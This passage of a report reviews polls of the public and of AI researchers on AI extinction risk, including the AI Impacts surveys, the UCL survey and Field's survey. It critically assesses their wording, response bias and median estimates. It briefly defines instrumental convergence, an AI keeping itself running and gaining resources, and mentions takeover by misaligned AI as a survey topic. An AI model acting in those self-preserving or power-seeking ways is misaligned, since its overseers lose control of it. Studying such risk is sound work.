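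About 80% of these students thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85% thought the Chinese government should regulate it. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, came last in a list of likely causes of extinction. But when students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk got the second-highest number of first-place votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy.

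Such students may become influential, but they don't represent China's 1.4 billion people. They had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which could have made them cautious about contradicting official policy. This matters most for the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority agreed with the government. Corvino and Li found no literal Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", so they wrote "frontier AI" instead.

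A survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, supports the same conclusion. Corvino and Li report that 27% of its Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. By contrast, 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services.

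There appears to be no published national poll in China or India on whether superintelligence should be prohibited, and no survey from India comparable to the student survey. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, finds that people in both countries are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons are. A June 2026 Public First survey covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, but they could have been thinking of jobs, deepfakes or extinction.

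In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries, including Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, about the likely causes of human extinction. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, by English, Posthofen and colleagues, reports that an average of 13% chose robots or AI, one point behind bees dying out. It concludes that these publics seem unlikely to consider AI an existential threat. That conclusion is too strong, because respondents could pick only three causes, and someone seriously worried about AI might still have thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely. No published poll appears to have asked people across continental Europe whether superintelligence should be banned.

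### How far the American pattern extends

British opinion is close to American opinion wherever pollsters have asked similar questions. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to humanity, compared with 75% of Britons in a poll with similarly mild wording. Britons were also about as divided as Americans over falling behind other countries. In Public First's 2024 poll, 43% of Britons preferred responsible development even if countries like China took the lead, and 39% preferred to stay at the frontier. Americans split 43% to 37% when Public First offered them a similar choice two years later.

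English and colleagues drew on surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries. In every country polled on the question, a majority preferred effective regulation, even if it slowed AI down, to letting companies develop AI freely. This included Spain, where people were the most positive about AI. The Chinese students were more positive still and supported regulation by an even larger margin, so enthusiasm for AI doesn't necessarily make people want less oversight.

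Support for a pause or a ban probably does not extend as far. In 2018, Americans who expected advanced AI to be good for humanity were much more likely to support building it. If the same is true elsewhere, a ban would be less popular in the more hopeful countries of Asia and Latin America. The Chinese results on a pause fit this, but those results come from one elite group and one survey by a research organisation, and neither asked about banning superintelligence. The polls that did ask about preventing superintelligence come almost entirely from the United States and Britain, which together have about 5% of the world's population.

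## The AI Impacts surveys of researchers on extinction risk

Most claims about what AI researchers think of extinction risk come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run four times. In the latest published results, from October 2023, the median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Critics have objected to the survey's funding, wording and response rate, and have questioned whether researchers can predict such things at all. The survey is still good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but the 5% figure is an unreliable estimate of the risk itself.

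Grace ran the fourth survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since, so the newest figures are three years old.

### The surveys from 2012 to 2023

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a short questionnaire that the two philosophers sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence in less than 30 years, and they saw about a one-in-three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But two of the groups were attendees of conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, who probably took superintelligence more seriously than most AI researchers did at the time.

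For the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, Grace and her collaborators wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 they repeated the survey with a randomly chosen half of the people who had published at those conferences the year before, and 738 of them, or 17%, replied. They kept almost all the questions the same, so the answers can be compared over time.

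The 2023 survey was much larger. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work. Of the 18,459 people who could have received the invitation, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team first offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50 or an equal donation to charity. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

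Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. The team assigned most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that it could cover more topics and compare different wordings of the same question. Before the survey, it asked test respondents to think aloud while answering, to check whether they understood the questions as intended.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues first published the results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A peer-reviewed version with the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, followed in October 2025.

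### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to assume that such machines will exist one day and to divide 100% among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

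Near the end, each person also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table combines figures from both versions of the paper.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
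| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, one in ten researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. A median of 5% means that when the answers are ranked, the middle researcher gave a 5% chance of such an outcome. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) notes that this is commonly misread as 5% of researchers expecting one.

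Some of the answers are inconsistent. Extinction from AI advances includes extinction from losing control of AI, so the second can't be more likely than the first. Yet the answers to the question about loss of control had a median twice as high and a mean 3.2 points higher. Different people answered the two questions, but random assignment should have made the groups alike, and chance alone would produce a gap in means this large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency. Mentioning a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine and therefore makes it seem more likely.

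Largely the same people also gave different answers depending on the type of question. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, but the mean for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 14% to 19% when they considered it by itself. An extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as extinction or permanent disempowerment, especially if high-level machine intelligence is certain to exist. Dividing up a total reminds people to leave room for the good outcomes. Some respondents may also have thought of disempowerment as bad rather than extremely bad.

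It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Grace counts this among the survey's real weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which responds to critics. She included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity. But some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, and she says there is some evidence that the share for extinction itself is low. News stories that reported the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity were therefore less accurate than the paper.

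### Little change since 2016

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the share who put the probability at 50% or higher rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts. Over the same period, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%.

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Americans became more worried about AI, but researchers did not. Their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On the two extinction questions that appeared in both years, the medians stayed the same and the means changed by about a percentage point or less.

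Grace and colleagues note that a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a lower median for "extremely bad", 2%. Zhang's team asked 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML about the same five outcomes, and about 20% of the people invited took part. The difference between 2% and 5% is small compared with the disagreement among researchers, but it shows that the median can vary between surveys of the profession.

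### Hope, speed and safety research

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. This group made up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of the headline 58% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

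These answers are about high-level machine intelligence, not superintelligence specifically. According to the preprint's summary, 68.3% expected more good than bad from "superhuman AI", but the questionnaire used the term "high-level machine intelligence", as does the journal version. Machines could outperform human workers at every task without being far better than the best humans. A few hundred respondents estimated how soon AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 60% chance within thirty years.

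AI Impacts also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current speed, and 38% faster progress (including 16% who chose "much faster"). Respondents had no option to choose a stop, and someone who would be more optimistic about slower progress might still oppose a law to enforce it. AI Impacts did not ask whether superintelligence should be banned, and the answers on speed give little support to people who cite the survey as evidence that researchers want a ban.

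Opinion may have shifted since the 2023 survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The two results are hard to compare because the 2023 question treated all AI projects alike, and a researcher could want companies to slow frontier development while hoping for faster progress in other areas, such as medical imaging.

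There was more agreement on safety research, which AI Impacts defined as work aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. In 2023, 70% thought society should give it higher priority, up from 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. That majority includes people with different worries, because the examples of safety research ranged from making algorithms easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks. Adding an example about bias in AI did not change the answers.

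Some respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with highly capable systems, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A machine might achieve the goal it was given in a way that its makers would hate. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. These views are consistent if they believed that dangerous systems were decades away, or that nobody yet knew enough to make progress.

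More familiar dangers ranked higher than loss of control. Of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information worried the most respondents, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When asked to what extent concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question didn't specify whose concerns or which risks, so we can't tell whether they meant fears of extinction.

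### Who replied

A response rate of 15% is normal for this kind of survey. The *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%. Based on that analysis, a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be expected to get about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by University College London got 4%. The AI Impacts results could still have non-response bias if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

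We can work out how strong such a tendency would have to be. If a share $s$ of the respondents hold a view, and people who hold it were $k$ times as likely to reply as everyone else, the share among all the people invited is

$$\frac{s/k}{s/k+(1-s)}$$

Of the researchers asked about human extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, 47% put the probability at 10% or higher. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as other researchers to reply, the true share would be about 31%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 23%. Only a very large response bias would reduce them to a very small minority.

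The median is more sensitive to who replied. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If these people were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up only half of the researchers invited. If they were even more likely to reply, the true median would be below 5%, and could be 2% or 3%. The headline figure would then be wrong, but this would hardly change what a government should do.

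Grace gives several reasons to think the bias was small. People who knew only that the survey was about AI progress had little reason to join or refuse because of extinction. About 15% of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who left early or skipped the extinction question were all among the least worried.

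In 2022 she also sent invitations under different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The response rates were similar. She doesn't call this a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe were probably more likely than others to reply, as Grace accepts. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, so did 53% of the other respondents.

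Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given the subject "very little" thought, or "a little", which the questionnaire illustrated with "It has come up in conversation a few times". Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a fifteen-minute survey to warn the world about it, so activists cannot explain the 5% median. But some of these respondents must have come up with a number on the spot.

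By comparison, the self-selected Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed had a median in the 40–60% range before the talk. That survey used an adapted version of the extinction question and took place in 2026, so the audience's interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, if people with a strong interest in AI risk had dominated the AI Impacts sample, its figure would probably have been much higher than 5%.

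Some known biases go in the other direction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and the median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher among those who did. Women also replied less often and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about one in ten of the researchers invited were women. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys like this one may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This could lead them to expect powerful AI sooner, to worry less about it, or both.

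### How many people answered each question

Another criticism, that only a few people answered the questions about extinction, comes mostly from misunderstanding the survey's design. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, and 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, answered the version they were given. Of these, 655 answered the version with a 100-year limit. A random group of that size is large enough to give a margin of error of about 4 points on the 41% who put the risk at 10% or more.

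The criticism is fairer for 2022, when the two extinction questions received 149 and 162 answers. With 149 answers, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 8 percentage points. More than a quarter of respondents also did not finish that survey. The 2023 results are close to those of 2022, which makes it less likely that the earlier medians were a fluke, but the 2023 survey is the better source for a precise figure.

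### Funding and framing

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspect the influence of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has become increasingly concerned with extinction from AI. Several of AI Impacts' backers have ties to the movement.

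Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder. Much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then bias the results on purpose. Her reply addresses the charge of deliberate distortion, but not the more plausible worry that people who already think extinction is a central question will write a questionnaire that makes it look like one. The anonymised data and full list of questions are public, so others can at least check the wording and the analysis.

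Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and refused to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. His refusal is an example of non-response bias, since he stayed out because of his opinions. Grace says a tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents had similar reasons, though she doubts the share is that high.

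Dietterich's objection to the assumption about high-level machine intelligence applies to only one of the four questions on catastrophe. The other three, about extinction or disempowerment, did not require this assumption and produced higher means, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the results. He may still be right that asking about extinction at all makes it seem more plausible. Around half of the respondents first rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality, but AI Impacts does not report whether this changed their later answers.

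Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation" without specifying how AI would cause extinction. This is a reasonable concern about interpreting the answers, since two people who both say 5% may be imagining unrelated disasters. But specifying a mechanism would not necessarily have lowered the numbers. The one version of the question that named a broad cause, loss of control, had the highest median and mean.

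Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts did not include the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers there might well have given lower probabilities of extinction, because some people in that field consider extinction risk a distraction from present harms. Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because senior ones get too much email. That may be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

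### Whether 5% means 5%

People who aren't used to estimating small probabilities may write "5%" when they only mean "very unlikely". A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues provides some experimental evidence for this. College graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

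Grace doubts that this happened in her survey. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and it would be odd if they too had meant a near-zero risk. AI researchers also have more mathematical training than most college graduates. Finally, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher numbers. If 5% were only a careless first answer, they should have given much lower ones.

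This is a convincing reply to the claim that researchers think the risk is negligible, but a weaker defence of 5% against, say, 1% or 2%. People may choose a round number like 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", so a median of 5% is weak evidence of their exact level of belief. Medians in polls of the American public ranged from 1% to 15%, perhaps partly because of the answer options. AI Impacts has not tried the "1 in X" format on researchers, so nobody knows how much it would change their answers.

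### Researchers as forecasters

Knowing how current AI systems work does not make researchers good at predicting the long-term future of a technology or a society. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results on timing give plenty of reason to doubt the forecasts. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. Another group considered a milestone that is nearly the same, the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later.

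The dates also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach certain levels gave 17 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for the chance that it would exist after a fixed number of years gave answers that implied 34 years. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence had also moved 13 years earlier in the short time since the 2022 survey, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

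Respondents also disagreed widely on many questions, so a good number of them must be very wrong. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. But when a change in wording moves the average by decades, at least one of the two averages must be wrong.

Unreliable forecasts of the speed of progress don't show whether researchers set the extinction risk too high or too low. If AI advances faster than they expected, some might raise their estimates because there is less time to make it safe, while others might lower them because AI has become very capable without causing a catastrophe. Unlike weather forecasts, the extinction estimates also have no past cases to check them against. The 5% is a summary of opinions, and it would be a mistake to use it in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measurement.

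AI Impacts still defends asking, because any decision to speed up or regulate AI already depends on guesses about its dangers, and the guesses of a few thousand well-informed people are probably better than those of whoever happens to be making the decision. Grace also says that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax, but the survey is strong evidence that it isn't. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and responding with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact figures. Dietterich, who refused to answer her questions, similarly wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

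## Surveys of what researchers worry about and want

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers how likely extinction is. Other surveys have asked what worries them most about AI, how fast it should develop and when anyone should build AGI. In the largest of these, only about 3% of respondents named an existential threat as their main worry, which is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction. More respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible than supported it. But nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of researchers whether superintelligence should be prohibited, and this is the largest gap in the evidence on expert opinion.

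### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers around the world, which a team at University College London (UCL) ran in summer 2024. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. Of those who replied, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and about a quarter worked in the United States.

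O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 answers, about 4% of the people invited, after leaving out anyone who hadn't finished or hadn't ticked the consent box. They offered no payment and reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts uses the 4% figure to argue that its own survey, which had a 15% response rate, is more reliable.

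O'Donovan and colleagues, the UCL team, also object to the AI Impacts survey's use of probability questions. They argue that such questions treat researchers as forecasters, hide how uncertain and divided they are, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

3,718 people wrote answers. Team members sorted these by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The table shows the four most common categories and several others related to superintelligence.

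| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but its rank depends on how finely the team divided the answers. "Alignment and control" covers the fear that AI will not follow human values or obey people, which is the usual explanation of how AI could cause extinction. The two categories together make up 7.4% if no answer was in both, slightly more than jobs. The last five rows add up to 12%, although some of those answers have little to do with catastrophe, such as one under "advanced AI" that read "I think the most interesting one is AGI." The share of respondents whose main worry was losing control of advanced AI, or something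 close to it, is therefore probably between 3% and 12%.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, wrote an article about the results titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The title's answer is too strong, because the survey asked for people's greatest worry, not everything that concerned them. She is more careful in the article itself, where she writes that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story" and that more people wrote about controlling future AI.

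### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and is almost certain that criminals will use AI for fraud this year. If a survey asks for her one greatest worry, she might well say fraud, because it is already happening or because she knows people who have lost money. In principle, every researcher in the UCL survey could have put the chance of extinction at 5% without any of them naming it as their greatest worry.

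Conversely, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might still name it first because nothing else would be as bad. The share of people who name a danger first is therefore weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

In the AI Impacts survey that produced the 5% median, the spread of false information worried more respondents than any other scenario, so many researchers probably combine these views.

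The UCL question is still a useful measure of salience because it did not suggest any answers, and it is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. The low response rate is a limited problem here. Even if researchers whose main worry was extinction were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be under 7%.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. That doesn't follow from the survey alone, because someone who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction could agree that it is few researchers' main worry and still think governments should prioritize it, since the harm would be so great.

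Researchers also answer differently when asked what is plausible. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a 2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for language technology researchers, in which 58% found AGI concerning and 36% agreed that a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war was plausible. A campaigner could accurately cite the 36%, and a sceptic the 3%.

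### Views on the pace of development

The UCL team also asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that about 40% disagreed and 29% agreed. Researchers were still much more positive about AI than the public. Of the researchers, 54% said the benefits outweighed the risks, 33% said they were about equal and 9% said the risks were greater. At least a quarter must therefore have opposed maximum speed even though they thought the benefits at least matched the risks.

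The 40% who disagreed did not necessarily want a pause. A researcher who wanted just one more month of safety testing before each release could reject "as quickly as possible". The question also covered all AI, not just the most advanced systems.

About half of respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so respondents may have had different systems in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to support rapid development, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed). Perhaps people who expect AGI also expect it to do more good and more harm.

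Two other results suggest that many researchers would be uncomfortable with strict control over advanced AI. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, which usually means that anyone can download and modify them. This is hard to reconcile with their most common worry, malicious use, and a government could not easily withdraw a dangerous model once people had copies. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) also reports that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning more in how people use AI than in what researchers develop. Researchers with that view might not accept that building superintelligence should require public support.

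Many AI scientists see both large risks and large benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, in which 41% saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. About 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

### Field's question about when to build AGI

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked experts when, if ever, people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. That is a higher bar than human-level AI and fairly close to superintelligence. Respondents could choose "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or developing more powerful and general systems "as fast as possible".

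The AI safety researchers, who were the most worried group, mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", preferring a delay to a permanent ban. People in industry were more divided, and about 36% of them preferred rapid development. Field found little agreement within or between the professional groups. Academics were by far the largest group.

But these groups were small. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. His percentages for each profession are consistent with a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The 36% of industry respondents who wanted rapid development were therefore about five people. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field attended, so they may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

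He also asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give each group's average.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
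| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field treats the 77% in the last row as a point of consensus. However, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them. That is reasonable, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Agreement with the last statement therefore doesn't show how large respondents think the risk is, or whether they want anyone to slow down.

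### Does knowing the arguments make experts more worried?

Field found that many experts did not know basic terms from AI safety research. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also try to keep itself running and gain resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. About 58% were similarly unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors.

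People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. At most about 25 people knew scalable oversight well. Safety researchers also know these terms because of their jobs, and people who are already worried are more likely to take such jobs, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

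Field also ran an experiment that could have separated the two explanations. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Worry increased slightly afterwards, but he could not distinguish the change from chance. Only 87 people continued past this stage, roughly 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading for a few minutes is also very different from knowing a subject, so Field's explanation remains possible.

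### The AAAI panel and Pew

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Almost any researcher would say they want an acceptable balance, and wanting one doesn't rule out building AGI later, or even now if the benefits are large enough.

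In the AAAI panel's report, about 70% of respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there are fully developed mechanisms to control it. This is the clearest evidence that many researchers would not support a stop. But a respondent could have rejected that condition because "fully developed" sets an impossible standard, or because AGI research includes research on making AGI safe. The question was also about AGI, so a respondent could have opposed halting that work and still supported a ban on superintelligence.

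In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up the AI methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has advanced a lot since then, so this figure is best read as a record of what researchers believed in 2025. That belief may also help explain why so few wanted a halt, because people have little reason to stop research they expect to fail. Researchers who have since changed their minds about the technology may also think differently about a halt.

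Pew Research Center (2025) compared 1,013 AI experts in the United States with 5,410 adults from its random panel. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But similar shares of both groups, about 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Evidently, some experts who expect AI to be good for the country do not trust companies to develop it without supervision. Worrying about weak regulation does not imply support for a pause, which is a much stronger position.

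### How the choice of experts changes the result

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering for leaders in the field of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers.

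Part of the difference may come from the question, which did not mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or a pandemic. One wrote that most of their probability of extinction came from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power.

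The figures are probably high mainly because of who attended the summit. Somebody who thinks extinction is almost impossible is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it, and the organisers would have had little reason to invite them. The attendees may know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but their answers can't show what informed people in general would think. Anyone who reports that "AI experts" see a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment should say that the experts were 59 people at a summit on existential risk.

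The summit survey again shows that thinking a risk is likely is different from wanting more resources spent on it. Attendees rated whether their field should put more or fewer resources into several problems. On average, they leaned slightly towards fewer for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while 73% wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Some presumably thought misaligned AI already received a larger share of the field's money and attention.

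A different group of researchers expressed strong concern in interviews but did not agree on what to do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former employees of leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. AI that could design better AI, which then designed something better still, might quickly lead to superintelligence. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that progress would explode in this way.

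Almost all of the 25 supported measures to make AI companies more transparent, but they disagreed about regulatory "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. The interviewers had contacted 182 people, many because they had written about self-improving AI or because other participants recommended them, so the 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole profession. The split on red lines is more informative because it suggests that even researchers who take the danger seriously can disagree about prohibitions.

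Surveys of "experts" may not include many AI researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep seeking global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports that respondents worried mainly about misuse by adversaries, which 72% placed among the top three threats. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts, whose main concerns included disruption of the labour market, threats to democracy and AI companies gaining influence over their regulators. These surveys don't show what AI researchers think, though the respondents may understand governments better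 than computer scientists do.

### The question nobody has put to researchers

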